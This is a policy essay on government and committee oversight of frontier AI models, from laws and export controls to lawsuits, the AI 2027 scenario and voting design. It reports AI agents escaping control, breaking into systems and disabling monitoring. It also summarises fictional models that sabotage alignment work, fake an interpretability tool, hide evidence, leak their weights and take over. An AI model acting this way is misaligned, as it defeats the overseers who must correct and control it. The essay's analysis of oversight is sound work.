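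The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development, and signatories agree to develop, release or use a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has to think about risk well before release. If it decides never to sell the model, it can argue that the Act doesn't apply.

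| Law | Does it cover internal-only models? | What must the company report, and to whom? | Can an official block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, in the published framework and in confidential summaries | Risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No. Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
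| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes, on similar lines to California | Safety incidents within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No. Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Disputed | Models that pose systemic risk to the Commission, and serious incidents to its AI Office | Yes, on the EU market, backed by fines. It has no clear power over internal use |

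### Testing by invitation

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. They agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

CAISI can test a model without an agreement if anyone can download it. In May 2026, it judged that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But CAISI needs an American company's permission to examine its internal-only models.

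The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute also needs developers' permission to test their models. It has tested unreleased models from the leading American developers since 2024, but it has no legal power to demand a model or to stop a company from using or releasing one. Its findings can be unwelcome, as with the unrequested attacks it saw in Astra. A company that dislikes them could give the institute less access next time, though this would look bad if the public found out.

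A government can restrict a model even after helping to test it. Anthropic said it had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK institute and others before release (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). Three days after the release, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic said officials had given only a verbal description of the jailbreak that prompted the order.

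### The federal review of cyber risks

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the government early access to models with strong hacking abilities. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the process, which is meant to work as follows:

1. A developer offers its model to the government for evaluation.
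2. Agencies run it through a classified set of tests of its hacking ability.
3. If the model scores high enough, the government designates it a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, makes the designation. The executive order contains no criteria for choosing the partners.

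The review's legal basis is weak. An executive order can tell federal agencies what to do, but it can't create a duty for a private company unless a statute gives the president that power. This order doesn't try to create one, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) points out that the order expressly bars reading any of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval.

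The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. They finalised the framework in August, but the White House hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers presumably know what they have agreed to, but the public can't tell how high a model must score to be covered or what happens when the government finds a problem.

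The review also has little to do with internal use. The 30 days run up to the date outsiders get the model, so a developer that never plans to share a model has no obvious reason to submit it. And the tests measure only hacking ability. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was dishonest and exceeded its permissions, and a model with those faults could still pass a hacking test.

### Export controls

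Export control is the binding federal power that officials have used. The June order against Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, notifying one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the order. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

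Both grounds depended on the new claims that an AI model is itself something the department can control and that letting someone use it is an export. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, calls the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic complied, and the department lifted the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered either claim.

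The US government can also use this power very quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). The department never published the letter, and nothing about the order appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government normally announces its rules. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, complained at a G7 lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the United States could turn off the switch "from one day to the next".

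Export controls can reach an internal-only model because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The June letter applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees until the department exempted them from the rule for Mythos 5 two weeks later. A similar letter about an unreleased model could disrupt a research team with many foreign members. But American employees could still use the model and train it further, so the letter would be a poor way to deal with a model that the company can't control.

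In November 2026, the department removed the standing export control on the weights of advanced models while tightening its rules on chips, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The control was part of a wider Biden administration rule that the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce. To restrict a particular model, an official will probably now have to write to its developer, as in June.

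The threat of another letter may also pressure developers to take part in the voluntary review. *License To Model* describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. On 26 June, the day the department relaxed its order against Anthropic, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and hoped for wider release within weeks. The developer had just seen Anthropic lose its best product in an afternoon, which may have influenced its decision, though it may have agreed for its own reasons.

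### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The agreement is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

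A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company tells customers that it follows certain safety practices and doesn't, a regulator or state attorney general can accuse it of deception. California is already making that argument about OpenAI's earlier statements on safety. The companies may therefore have taken on slightly more legal obligation than they intended, but only if their commitments are clear enough for someone to show that they broke them.

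Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

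Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* describes a charter that gives the Force 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. The deadline would fall around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The Force will also review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, and suggest ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump didn't say what powers the Force would have.

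The Force has nevertheless told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It seems to have no penalty of its own for companies that miss the deadline, but they still have good reason to comply, because its members run agencies that can investigate companies or decline to buy from them.

### Bills that would allow officials to block a model

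As of early December, three bills in Congress would give the federal government explicit power to block dangerous models. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim says this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing. The June executive order, however, expressly does not authorise mandatory approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to examine the models.

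The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, deals most directly with internal-only models. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim thinks this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

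The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in early 2027, most of it would apply from the second half of 2028, and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. The bills will have to be reintroduced when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have promised to regulate AI, which improves the bills' chances of passing, but Trump could still veto them.

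### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Without a law that lets officials block a model, states have turned to the courts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in. His claims rest on general laws that are much older than frontier AI.

One claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that the company misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's argument that the possible harm to businesses, public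 institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

The complaint says OpenAI reported more than 80 occasions in tests when its agents escaped its control. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", but this doesn't mean that there were 80 cyberattacks. The complaint also says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The last allegation matters for internal deployment because a model with such access might be able to interfere with the tools for monitoring it.

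Bonta wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the return of any money or property it gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. It could instead count each misleading statement or each misled customer, which would make the total much higher. Still, the court orders are the remedy most likely to change what OpenAI does, because they could cover training, testing and internal use. No California official can restrict these activities directly under SB 53.

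OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the break-in, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

Other companies' failures aren't much of a defence to a claim that OpenAI endangered the public. Pusateri's point is stronger as an objection to making policy through lawsuits, since an order against one company would slow that company while its competitors carried on. The suit could also discourage disclosure. Bonta's most damaging number came from OpenAI itself, so other companies may search less thoroughly for incidents or describe them more vaguely. California could reduce this risk by seeking smaller penalties when a company reports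 an incident promptly.

### Other attempts to obtain a freeze

Four days before Bonta sued, the nonprofits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same court. Their demand is much more drastic than Bonta's. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, they want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current one.

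The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and they use the companies' own warnings as evidence. For example, Anthropic said in a 10 November filing to financial regulators that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This diversion may count as such a loss, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

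Getting into court is probably easier than writing a workable order. A judge would need a way to tell whether a new model was more capable than the last, and the industry hasn't agreed on one. The judge would also have to decide whether unreleased models count when identifying a company's best current system. If they do, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep using their strongest internal models and perhaps sell them. An order that froze each company at its own level would also keep Meta behind OpenAI, while companies outside the lawsuit continued to improve.

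Florida has asked for a more limited restriction. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models, and that safety standards should apply to the whole industry. A voluntary pause can weaken the case for a court order only while it lasts, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

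Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't consider alignment solved, so a judge who took that condition literally could bar the company from developing such models at all.

People were asking courts to freeze AI models well before 2026. In 2023, the plaintiffs in a proposed class action over data collection wanted to suspend both commercial access to OpenAI's products and their development until, among other things, an independent council could approve their uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025, a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had adequate safety measures. He writes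 in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI called the regulation of AI a "political question" for Congress and the president. That argument may well appeal to judges, since it gives them a respectable reason not to decide how capable AI should be. It is weaker against Bonta, who can point to a specific break-in and ask for specific changes.

### Whether officials should have a veto

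The best argument for an official veto is that companies have strong reasons to go ahead, while much of the danger falls on people who have no say in the decision. Under SB 53, a state official could read a confidential summary describing a serious risk from an internal-only model, but the law gives the official no power to stop the company from using the model.

The government also has something close to a veto already. In June it took two models off the market using an unpublished letter and a legal theory untested in court. A law could at least specify who may issue such an order, on what evidence, for how long, and how the company can appeal.

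Critics doubt that officials know enough to use a veto well. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models on its own. He suggested a public-private body that developers would fund and a regulator would back. The June order partly supports his view if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do what alarmed the government. But CAISI and the UK institute both have people who can test frontier models. The bigger problem in June may have been that the process didn't require anyone to consult those experts or explain their reasoning.

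The objection about delay changed policy most directly. An earlier draft of the June executive order gave the government 90 days with a model, and Trump withdrew a draft in May partly because of the review's length. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer". He wrote that companies could run the review alongside their other release preparations without losing time, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

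A review before release is workable because a release takes weeks to prepare anyway. Reviewing a model before internal use would be more disruptive, because staff want to start using it immediately. If a company produces a new model every four months and each one helps to build the next, a 30-day review would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter and a 90-day review by about three quarters. The company would see this delay as a serious drawback, but people who think AI research is moving too fast would see it as much of the benefit. A 30-day review would fit easily into the waiting period that Amodei wants US law to impose.

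Political pressure is harder to fix. Trump has told Clayton to keep the United States ahead, and Clayton says "the risk of not being first is high". An official with those instructions has a good reason to approve a model that worries the testers. States also have reasons to be lenient. AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, so these pressures aren't always decisive.

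Officials can also misuse a veto to punish a company. Before the June order, the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wanted to limit uses of its models, including fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic was fighting that label in court when the order arrived. The order may have been unrelated to the dispute, but outsiders could not check because the letter was unpublished and officials had given few reasons.

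That dispute also shows that the government is a customer with strong views about what it wants, which *License To Model* describes as unrestricted use of AI for all lawful government purposes, including warfare. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director decides which models need special treatment, and the government gets those models before anyone else outside the company. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. A model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful for both jobs, but the agency can no longer exploit any flaw it reports for repair. It might therefore prefer a powerful model to stay restricted for longer than safety requires, or resist a freeze that would take the model away from its own staff.

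It would be better to give a veto to the Commerce Department than to the NSA, because Commerce has less use for a hacking model, although the June order came from Commerce. It would help if the official could stop a model quickly for a short period but had to publish reasons and test results to extend the order, with classified details going to a judge. Most of these objections would then be weaker against stopping a model than against approving one. Stopping a safe model would delay the company by some weeks, but approving a model under political pressure could let a company keep using one it can't control.

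## Joint committees of company leaders and officials

A government could have officials and a company's leaders decide together on a joint committee, rather than give the officials a veto over the company's decision. No frontier developer appears to have such a committee as of early December 2026, so the fullest account of how one might work comes from a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), in which an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance, now a member of the Super Intelligence Force, has read it, according to Axios' *First look*.

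### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's best model is Agent-4, which it uses only internally. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and together they make roughly a year of progress in algorithms every week. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Agent-4 is misaligned. It plans to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the Spec, OpenBrain's written description of how its models should behave. The staff don't know this, but they have some evidence that something is wrong:

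- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 has been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks.
- Probes of its internal activity show copies thinking about deception and AI takeover when their work gives them no reason to.
- Experiments on other models suggest that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove scheming if it were there.

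The evidence doesn't prove that Agent-4 is scheming, because the probes often raise false alarms and the experiments only show that a problem would be hard to see. The safety team wants to freeze use of Agent-4, go back to the older Agent-3, and have it design a more transparent model, but OpenBrain's leaders hesitate.

Then someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by amending an existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and several government employees. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't list the members or say how many seats each side has, but the votes add up to ten.

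The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that AI could take over if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead, unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise of giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while research continues at almost full speed.

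### How each ending follows from the vote

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4. OpenBrain edits the Spec and retrains the model a little, and the warning signs disappear, but the model is still misaligned. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and ensures that none appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading models' thoughts, which gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The committee gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone.

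In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share, so they have to write to each other in English, which weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies contradict one another, which convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down, although Kokotajlo and colleagues note that most people needed far less evidence.

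Caution slows OpenBrain at first. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, but its replacement, Safer-1, speeds it up only 20-fold, and DeepCent catches up. OpenBrain recovers because the President forces five other American developers to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The better ending therefore depends on a lot more than the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it also makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they don't recommend either course.

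The committee has the same evidence in both endings, and changing just two votes would reverse the result. What OpenBrain does next matters at least as much as the vote. In the race ending, it trains away the warning signs, which leaves the committee knowing less than before. In the slowdown ending, its first step is fairly modest and produces the evidence that settles whether the model is misaligned. A committee that can't tell whether a model is misaligned should therefore look for the option that would teach it the most.

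### Would the model let the committee decide?

The best objection to the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 would resist being frozen. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could create a way to escape the network or quietly let a competitor steal its weights. It could also leak embarrassing facts about committee members who favour a freeze.

AI 2027 offers several replies. Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics. Trying to escape could expose it while it still had a good chance of winning without escaping. The committee could also lock the shared memory before Agent-4 learned of the decision. And if Agent-4 did manipulate the committee, the outcome would resemble the scenario's "race" ending.

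That last reply is fair, but it implies that the slowdown ending is less likely than it looks. The reply about secrecy is weaker, because locking the memory of so many agents would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the model guarding the network.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, has since written a version in which Agent-4 resists, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take its weights and covers their tracks. The President then orders Agent-4 and another company's model to test each other's alignment, under the supervision of the Department of Energy. Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The White House nevertheless concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders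 OpenBrain to stop every copy, but by then some are out of reach. The government sets up an Oversight Committee only afterwards.

The scenario's dates are also doubtful. When its authors published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people at most intellectual work, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also think it very plausible that no one would catch a model like Agent-4 scheming. These doubts weaken the scenario more as a forecast than as a thought experiment about committees. Whenever such a model arrives, a committee would need evidence free of the model's tampering and a way to act before the model can react.

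The AI Futures Project's own recommendations look quite different from the committee it described. In July 2026 it called for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, it wants several companies in several countries to scale up slowly and to be open about everything except their models' weights.

### Apollo Research's two bodies

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose a more ordinary arrangement of two bodies, which a company could set up without a crisis. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff tests each highly capable model before anyone uses it for practical work. The team also sets restrictions and writes a report for an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board.

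The board makes the final decision on whether the company may use the model internally. If it approves, it also writes the policy on which staff get access and for what purposes. It can ask outside experts for help, audit who has access, review usage every day, and order further tests. Automatic systems would alert the board to unusual activity and lock out users who break the rules.

Stix and colleagues suggest two ways to staff the board. The company could appoint independent experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Once models become a national security concern, the board could instead consist of people from selected government agencies. A board outside the government could still share test results and safety documents with an agency, which might get a veto over some decisions.

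This design is better than the fictional committee because the board reviews each model before internal use begins, when nobody yet depends on it, and none of its members runs the business. But its review starts from a report by company staff, and in the first version the company chooses the members. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be able to overrule or disband such a board, and cite what happened to OpenAI's directors after they dismissed Sam Altman.

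### Joint bodies proposed in 2026

The proposals industry leaders made in 2026 deal mostly with release. In July, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Wall Street firms fund and the US government supervises. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

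The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the idea, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation. The plans differ mainly in who would have authority. Both focus on models that a company wants to offer to others, so a developer could probably keep using an internal-only model without going to either body.

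By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that the authority would be independent of the government, set benchmarks for the companies' safety promises, and help developers test models before release. The companies had approached two former White House officials about leading it. Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products.

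The White House Accord doesn't create a joint committee either, since its board committees consist of each company's own directors. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord's flexibility but points out that the document doesn't explain when or how the government may intervene.

### The bird flu papers

The United States has used an expert board for a similar decision in biology. In autumn 2011, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The board's voting members were scientists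 and other experts from outside the government, while federal officials took part without a vote.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. In March 2012 it reversed its position, voting unanimously to support full publication of a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to support publication of Fouchier's.

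The board reversed its position for several reasons. The revised papers explained the results more clearly, and Fouchier had said that his virus didn't kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. Members had also heard a classified security briefing and learned more about how the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The original compromise had also failed, because nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to people who needed them. Restricting access is much easier with an AI model, because the developer can run it on its own servers.

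One board member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the second meeting to produce the result they wanted. The researchers who wanted to publish had supplied much of the new information. That is hard to avoid because they did the experiments, and a company presenting its own model to a committee would have the same advantage.

The board could only give advice. The US health department accepted its advice in April 2012, but the research was unclassified, and the authors and the journals had the final say on publication. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence, which he did. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

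The first recommendation still delayed publication by months, and flu researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind. But the viruses already existed when the board first met. A committee that considers only whether to release a model also starts its work after the model exists.

| Body | Members | What it decides | What evidence it has | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | Ten company leaders and officials at first, and up to 20 later | Whether to keep using Agent-4, and later changes to the Spec | Briefings by staff, and later the logs of all use | The committee, under the President |
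| Apollo's overseeing board | Independent experts or people from government agencies | Whether staff may use a model, who may use it and for what | A staff report, usage logs and any further tests it orders | The board, unless the company overrules or disbands it |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | Whether a model passes its tests before release | Its own tests | Developers while it is voluntary, the body once a pass is required |
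| Biosecurity board, 2011–12 | Outside experts, with officials who couldn't vote | What to recommend about publication | The papers, the authors' explanations and a classified briefing | The authors and the journals |

### Nine members and one report

A committee can make better decisions than any of its members, but only if they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose nine members vote on whether a model is safe to use, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least five are right is

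$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.90$$

The majority is right about 90% of the time, far more often than any one member.

Suppose all nine committee members rely on a single report from the company, and the report is right 70% of the time. They all vote the same way, so the committee is also right 70% of the time, no more often than one member would be alone.

Even a minority of members relying on the same source makes a committee much less accurate. Suppose four of the nine members rely on the company's report and the other five investigate independently. If the report is right, the committee needs only one of the five to be right as well, which is almost certain. If the report is wrong, all five have to be right, which happens 17% of the time. Overall, the committee is right about 75% of the time, so it loses most of the benefit of having nine members.

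A deceptive model could make things even worse. If its misleading evidence leaves each member right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of nine members will be right only 27% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The committee that Agent-5 manipulates is in roughly this position.

A joint committee should worry less about how many seats each side has than about where its members get their information. If the officials learn everything from the executives' staff, the committee in effect has one opinion, even with equal numbers on each side. It would do better to pay for a second investigation by people with their own access to the model and their own computers to test it on. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the outside researchers and the isolated copies of Agent-4 serve this purpose. Two teams reading the same altered logs would still make the same mistake, so the committee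 also needs at least some records that the model can't edit. This is already a practical problem, since OpenAI's agents have been able to switch off monitoring.

The choice of members depends partly on what each would lose by rejecting a model. Executives and officials can both have strong reasons to approve one. Independent experts have fewer conflicts of interest, though many have worked for the companies or hope to. A committee could let executives present evidence and answer questions without giving them a vote, as the biosecurity board did with officials. It would then be less of a joint committee, but it could still draw on the company's knowledge.

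### Voting rules and defaults

A simple majority treats the two possible mistakes alike, but using a dangerous model may be much worse than freezing the use of a safe one. The committee can allow for this by requiring more votes to go ahead. With nine independent members who are each right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or dangerous, the results are:

| Votes needed to use the model | Chance of allowing a dangerous model | Chance of freezing a safe one |
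|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 10% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 27% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 54% |

If half of the models the committee reviews are dangerous, raising the number of votes needed to allow a model from five to six is worthwhile when allowing a dangerous model is more than about 2.3 times as bad as freezing a safe one. For an increase from six to seven, the ratio must be nearly 13. Both ratios rise if dangerous models are rarer. A committee could sensibly require five votes to let a small team study a model and seven to let the model help design its successor.

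The enlarged committee in *AI 2027* goes further and requires every member to approve changes to the Spec. Unanimity suits changes that could give someone lasting control over the models, because the old text stays in force if anyone objects. It would be a bad rule for everyday use of a model, since one member with a grudge or a stake in a competitor could block any use.

The committee also needs a rule for when it can't agree. Its ten members can split 5–5, and *AI 2027* describes no rule for a tie. Agent-4 stays in use while the committee argues, so members who want to continue can get their way by delaying. At OpenBrain's pace, about four years of progress in algorithms would happen during four weeks of meetings.

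If use of a model stays frozen until the committee agrees, the company has a reason to produce good evidence quickly, but opponents have a reason to stall. A deadline would limit the stalling. For example, any three members could freeze use of a model for 14 days, after which the full committee would have to vote and publish the vote count. Training would need a separate vote, because a model can keep getting more capable while staff aren't allowed to use it.

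In an emergency, staff should be able to stop a model and have the committee review the decision afterwards. The committee shouldn't use systems that the model can read to discuss a freeze, or depend on the model's help to carry it out.

### Secrecy and appeals

A committee needs some secrecy because it will see unpatched software flaws, trade secrets and perhaps intelligence about foreign projects, and it may have to keep its plans from the model. But secrecy also hides weak reasoning. Although the biosecurity board met in private in March 2012, the public knew its members and the vote, so people could debate whether the meeting had been fair. An AI committee could similarly publish its membership, votes and main reasons immediately and withhold technical details until they were no longer dangerous.

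In the race ending, the safety team loses the vote and cannot appeal. An appeal to a judge or a second panel would help, particularly if staff as well as the company could bring one. The freeze on the model's use should stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise the company could keep using the model for months, and the model might train its successor before the appeal ended.

Appeals matter most before steps that nobody can undo. The biosecurity board could reconsider its first recommendation because the papers were still unpublished, but it couldn't have withdrawn them after publication. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone either. Waiting a week or two between a vote to publish and the publication would do little harm and give dissenters time to object.

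### A committee or one executive

Leaving the decision to one executive is dangerous partly because only one person has to be mistaken, reckless or dishonest for it to go wrong. Suppose anyone with control over the strongest model has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse it. The risk is then 10% with one executive, but less than 0.1% with a committee of nine independent members if abuse requires a majority, five or more, to be willing.

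The weak point is again the assumption that members are independent. A president could appoint loyal officials, and executives could agree to support them in return for protection. Members could also persuade each other that a power grab was necessary. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine one member telling himself that he must act before the President makes the models personally loyal to him, while the President believes he must act before an unelected chief executive does the same.

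After OpenBrain absorbs its competitors' computing power, the scenario's committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and the same number of officials, including the President. Its members can all read the logs of every interaction with the models, so none of them can secretly use a model to plot against the others. But the logs don't protect anyone outside the committee, and if the members agree among themselves, there may be nobody left with enough power to stop them. The committee has few supporters of the opposition's presidential candidate, and during the 2028 campaign the public hears only vague descriptions of it.

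Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either give up its power or end democracy and keep control indefinitely. Members who object might warn Congress or the press, and a divided committee couldn't use the models to favor one side. In their scenario, enough members vote to keep the election fair. This protection is weak because it depends on the consciences of perhaps a dozen people.

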